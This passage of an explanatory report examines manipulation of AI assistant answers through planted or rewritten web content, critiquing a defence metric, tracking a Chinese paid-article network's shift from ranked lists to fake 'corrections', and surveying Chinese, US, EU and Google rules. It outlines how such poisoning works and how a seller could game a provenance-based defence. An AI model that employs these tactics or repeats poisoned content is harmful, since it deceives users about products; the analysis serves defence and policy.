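Net = (g_a − g_d)/g_a + (g_d − g₀)/g₀

The first fraction is the share of visibility that the defence takes away, and the second is the supplier's gain or loss compared with the original page. The mechanism had the highest Net in all nine combinations, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

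This measure is seriously flawed because it can reward weaker defences. Net simplifies to g_d·(1/g₀ − 1/g_a), so when rewriting has raised a page's visibility, a defence scores higher the more of that visibility it leaves in place. Suppose rewriting raises visibility from 20 to 25. A defence that restores it to 20 scores 20 percent, but having no defence scores 25 percent. The published averages for product searches with one Gemini model imply that rewriting without a defence raised visibility by about 19 percent in the runs testing the mechanism and by less than 1 percent in those testing a warning prompt. Much of the difference in Net therefore reflects how well the rewriting worked rather than how well the platform resisted it.

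Direct ratings of quality are better evidence, and they show a smaller benefit. Language models gave the rewritten product pages an average of 0.760 under the mechanism and 0.741 under the best alternative. The answers scored 0.520 and 0.515, respectively.

Two other tests concern cheating. In one, the platform checked claims against a supporting page the attacker had created and missed a substantial share of the fabrications, so the researchers rely only on the page's earlier version. In the other, they told the supplier the rule, and Net fell but stayed well above the Net for the warning prompt.

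Relying on the earlier version of a page has weaknesses. The eight-hour battery life earns credit because the old page mentions it, whether or not anyone has tested the battery, so a seller could publish a false figure first and give it more prominence later. Honest newcomers would also be at a disadvantage, because a new page has no earlier version to earn it credit.

### Penalties in China

China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to online articles that promote products without a label. On 30 April 2026, about six weeks after CCTV's broadcast about the fictional smartwatch, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. In a bulletin on 2 September, the regulator named malicious marketing through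 GEO as a form of AI data poisoning.

The network that Tang and colleagues tracked changed its titles but kept publishing. Ranked lists, the example used in the broadcast, fell from 50 percent of paid articles on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14 to 22 percent. The number of accounts publishing paid articles each month did not fall after the broadcast.

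Ranked lists continued at first for one client, the bicycle brand that the network had declared the leader of its market. From March to August, 87 of the 118 articles that named the brand were ranked lists. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 were something else, mostly "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave what they claimed was the brand's real position. Most came from accounts that were already promoting the brand.

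The September change coincided with the regulator's bulletin, but Tang and colleagues cannot show that the bulletin caused it, because clients may have ordered different articles. The fall in ranked lists is measured from December, so part of it may have come before the broadcast. If the vendor was responding to the threat of punishment, it found a cheap way to lower q, the chance of getting caught, without giving up the business.

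The researchers suggest that regulators pursue agencies and groups of accounts instead of individual articles, since the bicycle brand alone had 188 accounts promoting it. An agency with many clients has more to lose than a throwaway account. Clients are harder to hold responsible, because a brand may pay for publicity without knowing how its agency produces it.

Consumer law in the United States and the European Union also covers some of this conduct. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. People who receive an assistant's answer based on a paid article may never see the article or learn who paid for it, so they could be deceived even if the company argues that only nine people read it.

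### Google's spam rules

Google can demote a site for spam without going to court, and its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* reports. The article warns that many popular tips for getting a brand into AI answers may now break the rules.

By 26 June 2026, Google had finished rolling out a spam update. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, uses the Cornell Tech paper to explain why manipulation is hard to stop at its source. Google relies on automated systems, human reviewers and user reports. A reviewer can recognise a network of fake review sites, but a 13-word comment in a long Reddit discussion is hard for anyone to notice.

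Demotion also means little to someone who posts on a site they don't own. Google's guidance on user-generated spam addresses the owners of those sites. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google extended the guidance in October 2026 to tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, reads the change as a sign of where manual penalties are heading. A platform owner who fears losing search traffic has a reason to delete planted pages. But Google's penalties apply only to its own search, so an assistant that uses a different search engine may still find a page that Google has removed.

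### Where each side draws the line

These defences and rules distinguish marketing from manipulation in different ways. Google's definition depends on whether someone is trying to deceive users or manipulate its systems. Under Chinese law, the test is disclosure, so Tang and colleagues count an unlabelled article promoting a client as covert advertising even if it is accurate. Xu and colleagues judge a new page by whether the original page supports its claims. People who do this work tend to defend it as accurate, as Brad Parscale did when he said his websites for Israel corrected false claims.

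Suppose a hot-tub maker pays a blogger to publish an accurate but unlabelled comparison in which its own tub comes first. The Chinese rule treats this as covert advertising. Google's reviewers would ask whether the article exists mainly to influence rankings. If the blogger had rewritten an older article containing the same facts, Xu and colleagues' mechanism would reward the new version for making them more prominent. The maker can say that it told the truth, and the article may leave some buyers better informed.

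A label would satisfy the Chinese rule and tell anyone who opened the article who had paid for it, but an assistant that summarised the article might leave the label out.
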